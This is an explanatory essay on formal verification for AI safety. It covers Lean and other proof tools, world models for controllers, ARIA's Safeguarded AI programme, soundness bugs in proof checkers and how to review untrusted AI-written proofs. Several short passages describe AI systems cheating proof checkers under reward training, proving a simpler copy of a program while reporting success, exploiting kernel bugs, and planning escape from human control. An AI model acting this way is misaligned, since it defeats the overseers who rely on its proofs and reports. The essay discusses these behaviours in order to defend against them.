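A system that experts have verified with both kinds of tool would allow a more direct comparison. One candidate is Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may access what. Fonseca notes in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Amazon first wrote Cedar's verified reference model in Dafny and later in Lean, but doesn't explain the change. The brittleness of solver-based proofs is a plausible reason, and it was part of de Moura's motivation for starting Lean. But without Amazon's reasons or a comparison of the effort, the change isn't evidence that Lean is better for this kind of work.

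The version of Cedar that customers use is written in Rust, and Amazon tests it against the verified model. In a passage that Fonseca quotes, Cedar's developers say they didn't deploy Lean code instead because few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and debugging a failure might require working through C code generated by Lean's compiler. Even if a mathematician can write the model and its proofs, other people have to be able to maintain the product.

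Another candidate is curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography. Yao lists dalek-lite as a project that applies Verus to this library. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes Dalek-Bench, a set of Lean problems from a separate effort to verify the library. If both efforts finish, comparing them could show which parts of the work depend on the tool and which depend on understanding the code. No library seems to have finished proofs in both Verus and Lean yet.

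### Lean as common ground

Several new tools bring program verification into Lean, which could make it easier for people to move between the crafts. They cover much of what Dafny, Verus and the C verification tools do:

- **Aeneas** translates Rust into Lean functions that don't change memory. Like Verus, it relies on Rust's ownership rules to leave memory out of the proof.
- **mvcgen** generates verification conditions for Lean programs with loops and changing variables.
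- **Velvet** is a verifier in the style of Dafny. Its users can let a solver prove a condition or prove it themselves with Lean's tactics.
- **Kraken** is a model of x64 processors, for verifying machine code that runs in a single thread.

These tools remove some of the barriers between the crafts. Someone who knows Lean can use the same editor, tactics and library for both, and can apply a theorem from Mathlib in a proof about Rust code. But users still need skills specific to software. Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* verifies a function that adds up an array with a loop. `mvcgen` produces the verification conditions, but the user has to supply the loop invariant. Here it can be that the running total equals the sum of the elements visited so far.

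Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust and verifying it with Aeneas. According to de Moura, software engineers maintain the Rust code and proof engineers maintain the proofs, which the system rechecks whenever the code changes. So even here, different people can specialize in each part. Lean's developers also say that the SymCrypt team verifies ordinary Rust, not a restricted subset. Runtime Verification had more trouble with Aeneas, perhaps because its code used features that SymCrypt avoids or because the tool has improved since.

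Verification experts have also moved to Lean. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist known for work on separation logic, used it to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. With help from Claude, he wrote 39,000 lines in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but Sergey still had to devise the new proof strategies. His case shows a verification expert learning a tool popular with mathematicians, whereas the transfer argument needs examples of people skilled in formalizing mathematics learning to verify software.

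There is also a technical obstacle, as Lean's developers acknowledge: generating verification conditions inside proof assistants "has not scaled so far". They note that researchers had already found the same problem in Rocq. Andres Erbsen, a software verification expert at Google, reduced the problem to a very simple program. It reads a number into b, copies it to a, and then repeats two instructions n times: a := a + a and a := a − b. The task is to prove that a equals the original number at the end.

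Each repetition is easy to verify, because b + b − b is b. A thousand repetitions should therefore take about a thousand times as long as one, but with Lean's standard framework for tactics, the time grows faster. This can happen if a tool writes out the value of a in full at each step without simplifying it, because a + a then doubles the expression's length. After ten repetitions, the expression would contain more than a thousand copies of b. A better tool stores the value once and refers back to it.

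Lean's developers built a new framework, SymM, that shares expressions in this way and reuses other work between steps. On a version of Erbsen's problem, SymM's running time grows in proportion to n, for n up to at least 1,000. Velvet used to be about three times slower than Dafny. After an intern moved it to SymM, it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks and competitive on the other three. The developers call these results preliminary, and 27 benchmarks can't show how the tool would perform on a large system.

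Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organization that develops Lean have started a much larger test called Signal Shot, which aims to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its Rust implementation. They plan to combine Aeneas, Mathlib, SymM and AI, and Lean's developers expect the work would be too slow without SymM. Parts of Signal's code use unsafe Rust, which lets programmers bypass the ownership rules that Aeneas relies on, so the project will need other methods for those parts.

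## The skills that world models call for

Someone who verifies a Rust program can start from an existing account of what each instruction does. No such account exists for a chemical plant or a power grid, so before anyone can prove that an AI system will run one safely, someone has to write a world model and decide how far to trust it.

### A tank and its controller

Suppose an AI system controls the temperature of a tank. Let x(t) be the number of degrees by which the tank is too hot or too cold after t minutes. Each minute, the controller removes a fifth of this error, and the surroundings add a disturbance w of up to 1 degree in either direction:

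x(t + 1) = 0.8x(t) + w, with |w| ≤ 1.

The specification requires the error never to exceed 5 degrees. If the error is at most 5 now, then a minute later it is at most 0.8 · 5 + 1 = 5. By induction, a tank that starts within 5 degrees of its target stays there forever. The set |x| ≤ 5 is an invariant set, which means that the system can't leave it once inside. Lean can check the step from one minute to the next:

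```lean
import Mathlib

theorem error_stays_small (x w : ℝ) (hx : |x| ≤ 5) (hw : |w| ≤ 1) :
    |4 / 5 * x + w| ≤ 5 := by
  obtain ⟨hx₁, hx₂⟩ := abs_le.mp hx
  obtain ⟨hw₁, hw₂⟩ := abs_le.mp hw
  exact abs_le.mpr ⟨by linarith, by linarith⟩
```

The lemma `abs_le` turns |x| ≤ 5 into −5 ≤ x and x ≤ 5, and `linarith`, the tactic that proved the midpoint theorem, finishes the proof. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) proves a similar theorem, including the induction, for a system without disturbances.

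Now suppose that a pipe is partly blocked, so the controller removes only 15 percent of the error each minute. The true coefficient is then 0.85, and an error of 5 degrees can grow to 0.85 · 5 + 1 = 5.25. If the disturbance stays at 1 degree, a tank that starts at exactly the right temperature passes the limit in the ninth minute, and its error eventually approaches 6.67 degrees. Lean still accepts the proof because the theorem assumes a coefficient of 0.8, so the mistake is in the world-spec gap.

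Engineers can allow for errors in the model by leaving a margin. The same argument works for every coefficient between −0.8 and 0.8, so a controller designed to remove 30 percent of the error would still be safe if it removed only 20 percent. But to choose the margin, someone has to know how wrong the model might be.

The proof covers every possible sequence of disturbances, including one chosen by an enemy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, because they doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. The world model can list what a person might do, and the verifier must check every case. For the tank, w could include an operator who opens a valve at the worst moment. But if the model allows for too much, the safety property may become impossible to prove. If w can be as large as 2 degrees, the error can approach 10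 degrees, so no proof can show that it stays below 5.

### Chance and unknown probabilities

When harm is possible but unlikely, the world model also needs probabilities. Suppose a machine has one fault and an AI system tries to repair it. Each attempt removes a fault with probability 10/11 and accidentally adds one with probability 1/11. The AI system stops when no faults remain, and the machine becomes dangerous if it ever has three.

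To bound the chance of danger, give the machine a score of 10^(k − 3) when it has k faults. The score starts at 0.01 and equals 1 when the machine becomes dangerous. If the score is now s, its expected value after the next attempt is

(1/11) · 10s + (10/11) · s/10 = s.

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never greater than its current value. The score is an example. The bound follows in three steps:

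1. Stop the process when the machine first has three faults, or after n attempts if that hasn't happened. The expected score at that point is still at most 0.01.
2. Let p be the probability that the machine reached three faults. Those cases contribute p · 1 to the expected score, and the others contribute at least 0, because the score is never negative. So p ≤ 0.01.
3. This is true for every n, so the chance that the machine ever becomes dangerous is at most 1 percent.

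Jean Ville published the general result in 1939. In the version given in Ramdas's *Proof of Ville's inequality*, a non-negative supermartingale reaches a level x with probability at most its expected starting value divided by x. In this example, the exact probability is 9/999, or about 0.9 percent, so the bound is close. For a large system, people may be unable to calculate the exact probability but may still find a suitable score.

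This guarantee also depends on the model. If each attempt really adds a fault with probability 2/11, the chance of danger is about 3.9 percent.

There are two common ways to model such ignorance. A Bayesian assigns probabilities to the possibilities. If 1/11 and 2/11 seem equally likely, the chance of danger is the average of 0.9 and 3.9 percent, or 2.4 percent. Under Knightian uncertainty, the modeller knows only that the true value is one of the two, and must plan for the worse case, 3.9 percent. The score above gives some protection of this kind, because it remains a supermartingale for any probability up to 1/11, even if the probability changes from one attempt to the next.

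### A common language for world models

The tank has a continuous state and no probabilities, while the machine has a discrete state and probabilities. Real systems combine these features. A heater is either on or off, for example, but the temperature changes continuously in both cases. Researchers call a system like this hybrid.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aims to create a common language for all such models. Its director, Nora Ammann, sets out the requirements in the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). The language should allow discrete and continuous states, including those that take infinitely many numbers to describe, such as the temperature at every point along a pipe. It should cover systems that evolve by fixed rules, by chance or by unexplained choices, and represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. It must also express neural networks, because the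 controller may be one. Ammann considers this more a practical problem than a theoretical one, because a neural network is just a continuous function, but tools need access to its internal structure to store and analyse it efficiently.

Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this language to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases. Specialists would still write their own kinds of models, such as differential equations or circuit diagrams, but tools could combine them.

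ARIA is betting on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how objects and the maps between them combine. A second tank shows what it could contribute. Let y be the error in this tank, which receives a fifth of the first tank's error through a pipe:

y(t + 1) = 0.8y(t) + 0.2x(t).

An engineer can verify the second tank alone by assuming that the pipe adds at most 1 degree. The first tank guarantees |x| ≤ 5, so the pipe adds at most 0.2 · 5 = 1 degree and the assumption is true. Both tanks therefore stay within 5 degrees, and nobody had to analyse them as one system. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

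*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), which ARIA funded, gives a general assume-guarantee rule with two conditions. The parts' guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, must imply every part's assumptions, and the parts' guarantees must imply the guarantee for the whole. Capucci and Myers state the rule once, in category theory, and it then applies to discrete machines, some random processes whose state is only partly visible, and differential equations. They leave practical tools to future work, so it isn't clear yet how much easier the theory will make verifying a real plant.

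Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. For more complicated surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write probabilistic programs for experts to audit, or a neural network could learn the model from data, as in Bengio's agenda. A single system can combine these approaches, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

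The strictest kind of world model comes with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physics. The simple model must allow for everything the detailed one can do, so if the simple model never reaches a dangerous state, neither does the detailed one. Refinement in the seL4 proof works the same way, so people who verify programs have relevant experience, though not with physics.

### Mathematics close to Mathlib's

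Much of the probability theory that world models need is already in Mathlib. The basic object is a Markov kernel, which gives a probability distribution over what comes next for each current state. In *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, Degenne (2025) uses the weather as an example. The probability of a good day is 0.8 after a good day and 0.4 after a bad day. Combining the kernel with itself gives the forecast for two days ahead, so if today is good, the probability that the day after tomorrow is good is 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.72. Degenne's development of kernels takes about 10,000 lines and also covers continuous states.

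A statement like "the machine never has three faults" is about an infinite sequence of random steps. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem combines a kernel for each step into one probability distribution over complete histories. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (2025) describes how the theorem was added to Mathlib.

Mathlib also has the theorem behind the 1 percent bound. Its *Optional stopping theorem (fair game theorem)* covers submartingales, whose expected value never falls. The negative of a supermartingale is a submartingale, so a user could derive the bound for n attempts in a few lines and then let n grow.

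Brownian motion is the standard model for systems subject to continuous noise. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025) contributed parts of the theory to Mathlib, and *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (2026) builds on that project to formalize the calculus that such systems require.

Mathlib has less of the theory of dynamical systems. Doll and Shames are building that theory in a separate library, described in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026). One of their main subjects is the Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system runs. For the tank without disturbances, |x| is a Lyapunov function, because it shrinks by a fifth each minute. *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I* (2025) notes that every system with a stable equilibrium has such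 a function, though finding one can be hard.

Doll and Shames's work shows how well a Mathlib contributor's habits suit this subject. Textbooks usually define stability for a point in ordinary space and a differential equation. They noticed that the definition needs only a function that takes a time and a starting state and returns the later state, so their version also covers sets of states and systems that move in steps. The proof of their main stability theorem doesn't assume that the state changes continuously, so it applies to hybrid systems too. The midpoint theorem became more general in the same way.

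But in July 2026 Doll and Shames still reported two important gaps in Mathlib. It had no general theorem that the solution of a differential equation exists for all time. Not every solution does. For example, if x starts at 1 and grows at a rate of x², it becomes infinite at time 1. Stability is a claim about all future time, so without such a theorem they couldn't complete a general proof about the stability of differential equations. Mathlib also lacked Carathéodory's existence theorem, which they need to treat a system with inputs as a map from inputs to outputs. They plan to add both theorems, which an experienced Mathlib contributor who knows analysis could do.

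ARIA's funding suggests demand for such mathematicians. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, at least nine of which have titles that mention category theory or one of its concepts. Together the projects are supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Mathlib's contributors are used to writing definitions for other people to build on.

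### Hybrid systems and randomized programs

Someone who verifies programs would treat the tank as a loop that runs forever and sets x to 0.8x + w on each pass. The invariant set |x| ≤ 5 is then an ordinary loop invariant. Someone who has learned to find invariants in Dafny would need to learn some control theory but could use the same proof method.

Supermartingales also connect the two fields. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites papers on both randomized programs and controllers. For a program that makes random choices, a supermartingale is similar to an invariant, except that it limits the chance of reaching a bad state instead of ruling that state out completely.

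Verifying hybrid systems takes more specialized knowledge. For the heater, it means proving that the temperature stays within its limits while the heater is on, while it is off, and whenever it switches. The proof involves differential equations for the continuous change within each mode and ordinary program logic for the switching. The prover KeYmaera X has its own logic for such systems and uses outside software, including Mathematica and SMT solvers, for some of the mathematics. VeriDrone, a framework in Rocq, also relies on solvers for some proofs.

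Doll and Shames see it as an advantage that users of their library don't have to trust a solver. But those users may have to do by hand what KeYmaera X does automatically. For the next few years, a project that has to verify a real hybrid system would probably benefit more from someone who knows specialized tools like KeYmaera X than from someone who knows Lean's library well. AI provers could change this by doing the extra work in Lean.

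Neural networks make it much harder to find an invariant or a supermartingale. Ammann expects AI to do most of this search by training a second neural network to act as the certificate. A small program that people trust would then check the result.

### Fitting the model to the world

In the tank example, the number 0.8 has to come from measurements. If the tank is always at exactly the right temperature, the data can't distinguish a coefficient of 0.8 from one of 0.85, because 0.8 · 0 and 0.85 · 0 are both 0. Mejari and colleagues prove a simple version of this in Lean. If an output is a known input times an unknown number, one measurement determines the number if and only if the input isn't zero.

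Even when the error is 2 degrees, a coefficient of 0.8 predicts 1.6 degrees a minute later and 0.85 predicts 1.7. A disturbance of up to 1 degree can easily hide this difference. An engineer can average many measurements, but this assumes that the disturbances cancel out over time and that the pipe doesn't become blocked in the meantime. The engineer also has to decide whether a straight-line equation is good enough and whether the model should include factors such as the weather.

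System identification studies how to build such models from data. Mejari and colleagues know of no earlier work that used a proof assistant for it. They also show that formalization can improve the field's theory, using a lemma from Lennart Ljung's standard textbook about recovering a noise signal from a filtered version of it. Suppose the filter subtracts half of the previous value from each value. If the noise at time t is 2^(−t), half of the previous value is also 2^(−t), so the filtered signal is always zero and nobody can recover the noise from it. Such noise has probability zero under the textbook's assumptions, but the lemma omits this exception. They found it because Lean requires a justification for changing the order of an infinite sum. In their corrected version, the recovery works with probability 1.

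A mathematician can therefore help establish what could in principle be learned from the data, but no theorem can show that a particular tank follows a particular equation. To check that, a project needs control engineers, statisticians and people who know the plant, and neither formalizing mathematics nor verifying software teaches their skills. AI may be able to help here too, but the recent successes of AI provers aren't evidence that it can, because a kernel can't check whether a model fits the world.

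### Whether a proof can reach the physical world

Researchers disagree about how far anyone can close the world-spec gap. Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) makes the boldest claim, that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software for internal errors, but nobody had a proof that the rover would land safely. One analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

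Dickson adds that the threats people worry about most are the hardest to model. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to people might require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. One reader fairly objected that the advocates had proposed narrower checks. Proving that a DNA synthesizer refuses a fixed list of known sequences requires no model of the body, but the proof wouldn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

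Omohundro wants to close the gap. In a comment on Dickson's essay, he argues that physicists have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on that theory. People are starting to write these models in Lean. He also points out that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that are easy to verify. His immediate goal is to protect infrastructure, for example by proving that hardware doesn't leak cryptographic keys.

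Other readers doubted that physics helps as much as this suggests. One argued that nobody has derived how water freezes from quantum field theory without using observations of water. Engineers choose a different approximation for each problem, test it, and overbuild to allow for what it leaves out. If so, a complete theory of physics doesn't remove the need to fit models to data. Another reader pointed out that the problem exists even within software. A programmer might prove exactly what a program does but still be unable to show that its harmless-looking requests never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database.

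Dalrymple and colleagues argue, in support of Omohundro, that accurate world models must be possible because an AI system that could carry out a complicated plan to escape human control would have to predict the world very reliably. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the system would need to predict only the consequences of its own plan, while a safety guarantee has to cover every plan the system might choose. The system's predictions might also be in a form that no human could audit.

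In *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, Quinn Dougherty takes a third position, advising people to leave the gap open. Proofs would then be one layer of defence among several. Dougherty compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places.

As a second layer, Ammann proposes monitors that compare observations with the world model while a system runs. In the tank with the blocked pipe and a constant disturbance of 1 degree, the error rises from 0 to 1 degree in the first minute and to 1.85 in the second. The model predicts 0.8 plus the disturbance for the second minute, so the disturbance would have to be 1.05 degrees to explain the reading, which is more than the model allows. A monitor with an accurate thermometer could therefore raise the alarm seven minutes before the tank passes its limit. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) applies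 monitoring to probabilistic guarantees.

The failure probabilities of safety layers can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, two independent safeguards that each fail once in a hundred times fail together once in ten thousand. But if the controller and the monitor share a broken thermometer, they can both fail at once. A proof about either layer alone won't reveal such common causes, so someone has to look for them.

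For now, Dougherty's advice seems the safer basis for planning. Omohundro's approach can narrow the gap where engineers control the design, as with a chip, but it offers no comparable method for a hospital or an economy. A project that tries to close the gap needs to hire physicists and engineers who can state their models formally, while one that relies on layered defence needs security specialists and people who understand how real systems fail.

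### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's own plan has moved towards software. The original thesis of early 2024 aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in the physical economy under mathematical guarantees. One part of the programme would have paid a team to develop AI specialized in writing world models and proofs. In November 2025, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that ARIA had stopped selecting that team. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem ten months later suggests he was right about proofs. It is weaker evidence about world models, because Claude had a published proof to follow.

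ARIA had set aside £18 million for machine learning, about 30 percent of the programme's £59 million, but moved it to tools. Ammann gives a political reason for other changes in the plan. ARIA had hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper that checks its proofs, but timely agreement now looks less likely. The programme therefore focuses on making society more resilient, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

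This reduces the need for people who train AI models and increases the need for software engineers. ARIA wants many AI agents to work on the same models and proofs at once, each with its own copy. The tools must merge the agents' work, identify which requirement a conflict violates, and recheck only what has changed. The people who build these tools need to know about databases and distributed systems as well as proof assistants. The programme also needs designers who can help people review what the agents produce.

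Starting with cybersecurity also changes what the world models contain. A model for a firewall mostly describes messages, the rules for accepting them, and what an attacker can do. It needs no differential equations or coefficients estimated from noisy measurements. People who verify programs already know how to write such models, although hardware and timing can still cause surprises. The mathematicians continue their work in the theory projects, 15 of which ARIA lists as active. Specialists in fitting models to data will matter more if the programme reaches power grids or medical devices, which Ammann names as later targets. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so its successors may have to do much of that work.

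## The skills that verifiers call for

A team that verifies a firewall doesn't have to build its own proof checker. Since October 2026, a single Lean command has been able to recheck a whole project with several checkers. The team mainly needs to know what a checker's acceptance of a proof depends on. Building a checker takes rarer skills, and everyone who relies on its results depends on the few people who have them.

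### Why a checker can be small

Someone could test whether 8051 is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, divides it exactly. But anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm with one multiplication that 8051 isn't prime. The check is the same whether the finder tried each prime in turn or noticed that 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7). The two factors are a certificate, an object that may be hard to find but is easier to check.

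A proof term works in a similar way. In Lean, a proof *f* that *A* implies *B* is a function, so applying it to a proof *a* of *A* gives a proof of *B*. To check this step, the kernel only compares the type of *a* with the type that *f* accepts. People may have spent years finding *f* and *a*, but the kernel doesn't repeat their search. It still has to do some calculations, so checking a very large proof can take hours.

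An SMT solver can produce a certificate too. Suppose a query assumes 2x + 3y ≥ 13, x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2. Doubling the second inequality, tripling the third and adding them gives 2x + 3y ≤ 10, which contradicts the first. The solver has to find the multipliers 2 and 3, whereas a checker only has to multiply and add. Alethe and LFSC are two formats for recording such steps, along with the values the solver substituted into "for all" statements. The solver cvc5 can write both, and a separate program can then check the steps without searching.

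### What the user still has to trust

The trusted base for a theorem in Lean includes the kernel, the logic and any axioms the proof uses. Most proofs in Mathlib need at most three axioms. One makes statements equal if each implies the other, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one lets people treat equivalent objects as equal. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and a leftover `sorry` appears in the list.

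Anyone who trusts set theory with certain extra axioms about very large sets has a strong reason to trust the type theory on which Lean is based. The mathematician Thomas Hales explains why in a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, Hales (2026), *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In 1997, Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into that type theory. He also translated a version of the type theory back into set theory with the extra axioms.

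Dafny's users rely on more software: the translation into verification conditions, the solver and the compiler. If an independent checker verifies the solver's certificate, users no longer have to trust the solver, but they still have to trust the translation. If the translation ignored 32-bit overflow, for example, the checker would accept a certificate for the faulty midpoint formula (a + b)/2.

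Running a verified Lean program also adds software to the trusted base. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* reports an attempt to break the Lean version of the zlib compression library that an AI had proved correct. A Claude agent ran the program 105 million times on automatically generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. But it did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and a way to make an unverified part of the program stop responding.

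### False proofs that checkers accepted

A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive integer and repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number N with 3N + 1, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because of a bug in the kernel.

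The bug was a missing check in the kernel's code; the underlying logic was sound. It affected certain definitions, such as one that defines a tree as a label together with a list of smaller trees. To handle the list inside the tree, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that parts of the original definition could disappear in this step before the kernel had checked them. With a suitably malformed definition, the kernel would accept a proof of `False`, from which any statement follows.

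The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda didn't have the gap in Lean's kernel, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a small example of the bug.

More bugs soon turned up. The August release notes of Lean (2026) list twelve changes to the kernel, at least five of which fix soundness bugs. Two of those five could have let false proofs past comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking unreviewed AI proofs, if the user hadn't added a second checker. AI helped find several of the bugs. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI, for instance, searched the kernel with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity. Nanoda rejected every false proof that the bugs he found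 would have allowed.

An invalid proof can also look checked even when the kernel has no fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a basic Lean function for cutting up text. The security company used the bug to make Lean's editor display its usual check marks next to a nonsensical proof of the theorem.

Solvers have soundness bugs as well. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in the part of cvc5 that handles arithmetic with remainders. People use that part to verify zero-knowledge programs, so the mistake could have led them to accept a faulty program as correct. TBTL found it while testing its own verifier. Replaying a certificate can catch such a mistake, but only if the solver can produce certificates for that kind of arithmetic.

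This doesn't mean that false theorems are common in practice. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. But a provable-safety project has to plan for an AI system that would exploit one unprompted.

### Smaller kernels, more kernels and verified kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks Lean's kernel does too much. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining types such as lists and trees. In systems like HOL Light, code outside the kernel derives the same definitions from a few basic axioms. A mistake in that code can make a definition fail, but it can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. HOL Light's kernel is only about 400 lines long.

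Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, also calls stored proof terms dead weight. HOL Light doesn't need them, because its programming language lets only the kernel's functions create an object of type "theorem". Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all of Selsam's bugs, which is good evidence that a second checker helps. Lean's developers add that a proof term can be checked on another machine, away from any malicious code in the original project. Paulson's argument for a smaller kernel still holds, since the Collatz bug was in the part that HOL Light leaves out.

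Lean users can now choose from many proof checkers. In late November 2026, Lean's Kernel Arena compared 36 of them on 97 invalid proofs, and nine checkers accepted at least one. The official kernel rejected all 97, but this is partly because its developers add a test whenever they fix a bug.

The strongest protection is a checker with a proof of its soundness. Breitner first tried to write one that would justify each step as it ran. For example, when it simplified (x ↦ x + 1)(2) to 2 + 1, it would also prove, in a simple form of set theory, that both expressions stand for the same set. This worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made the checker too slow.

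Breitner's next checker, con-leche, has a single proof that covers every step it could take, so it doesn't need to prove anything extra while it runs. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning each type corresponds to a set and each object of that type to an element of the set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people in the Lean community used con-leche to check it.

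Con-leche's proof still assumes that the set theory is consistent, and it relies on the official kernel, which checked it. Lean's compiler could also introduce an error into the running program. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a safeguard against this, a translation of con-leche into Rust called con-ron. Breitner used Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. A false proof could get past both programs only if Lean's compiler or runtime and Rust's had matching faults, which is very unlikely. Candle, a version of HOL Light, goes further in one respect, because its proof of soundness extends down to the machine code.

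Project size is now a problem too. One Lean project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura acknowledges that the current method of exporting proofs to other checkers doesn't work at that scale. He proposes a compact file format and checkers that reprocess only what has changed, and building these is mostly software engineering.

### When nobody trusts the author

Even a perfect kernel does not protect against a misstated theorem. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that reads almost exactly like the real one but is false because it allows a, b and c to be 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would soon be noticed because nobody could prove the theorem, but a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous.

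Such mistakes can hide in definitions. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them not in Mathlib, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a random error in a definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is a good argument if the author is honest, but a dishonest author could keep adjusting the definitions until the theorem became provable.

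A Lean proof may also fail to support the written argument that comes with it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof about solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The formal theorem may still be correct, but readers can't treat the Lean proof as a check on the written argument. Something similar happens in software when an AI finds a program too complicated to verify, proves a simpler copy correct and reports success.

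When reviewers don't trust the author of a proof, they should do at least the following:

- Read the theorem and every definition it depends on. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, an essay by two verification practitioners, recommends treating a new definition with as much suspicion as a new axiom.
- Ask Lean for the list of axioms.
- Run comparator with current versions of at least two kernels. Its sandbox matters because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles.
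- For software, confirm that the program in the proof is the one that people will run.

The essay's two authors have bet $256 on whether these defences will be enough. One expects that, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof of some notable result will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert discussion. He reasons that companies will train models by rewarding accepted proofs, which tends to produce models that cheat. The other, who writes extensions to Lean for a living, also expects cheating but thinks reviewers would catch it sooner. An exported proof is a file that can't run code, and experts can examine it with as many tools as they like.

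### Checking a neural network

Verifying a neural network is a different kind of problem. For the tank in the previous section, the error must stay within 5 degrees. Suppose someone trains a network to act as the certificate, and that it happens to compute

V(x) = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0).

This equals |x|. Each max is a ReLU, a standard neural network unit that replaces negative numbers with 0. The checker must show that if V is at most 5 now, it will be at most 5 a minute later, whatever the disturbance.

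The checker can't try every temperature, so it calculates with ranges. If the error x is between −5 and 5, the next error, 0.8x + w, is also between −5 and 5. Each unit's output is therefore between 0 and 5, and their sum is at most 10. This bound is valid but too weak, because the calculation doesn't account for the two units never being positive together. The checker can fix this by treating positive and negative errors as separate cases. In each case one unit is 0 and the other is at most 5, so the sum is at most 5.

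Each ReLU is either on or off, so 40 of them have up to 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. Practical tools use methods from solvers to rule out most of these early. When the controller is also a neural network, the next state depends on it, so the checker must find bounds for both networks together. Checking the certificate therefore takes far more than one multiplication, but the certificate is still useful because it replaces a question about an unlimited future with one about a single step.

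Rounding can also make a proof about real numbers fail for the network that actually runs. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the format can't represent 10¹⁶ + 1. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Failure is therefore more likely if a chip adds numbers in an unpredictable order. A sound checker has to model this arithmetic or allow for the largest possible rounding error.

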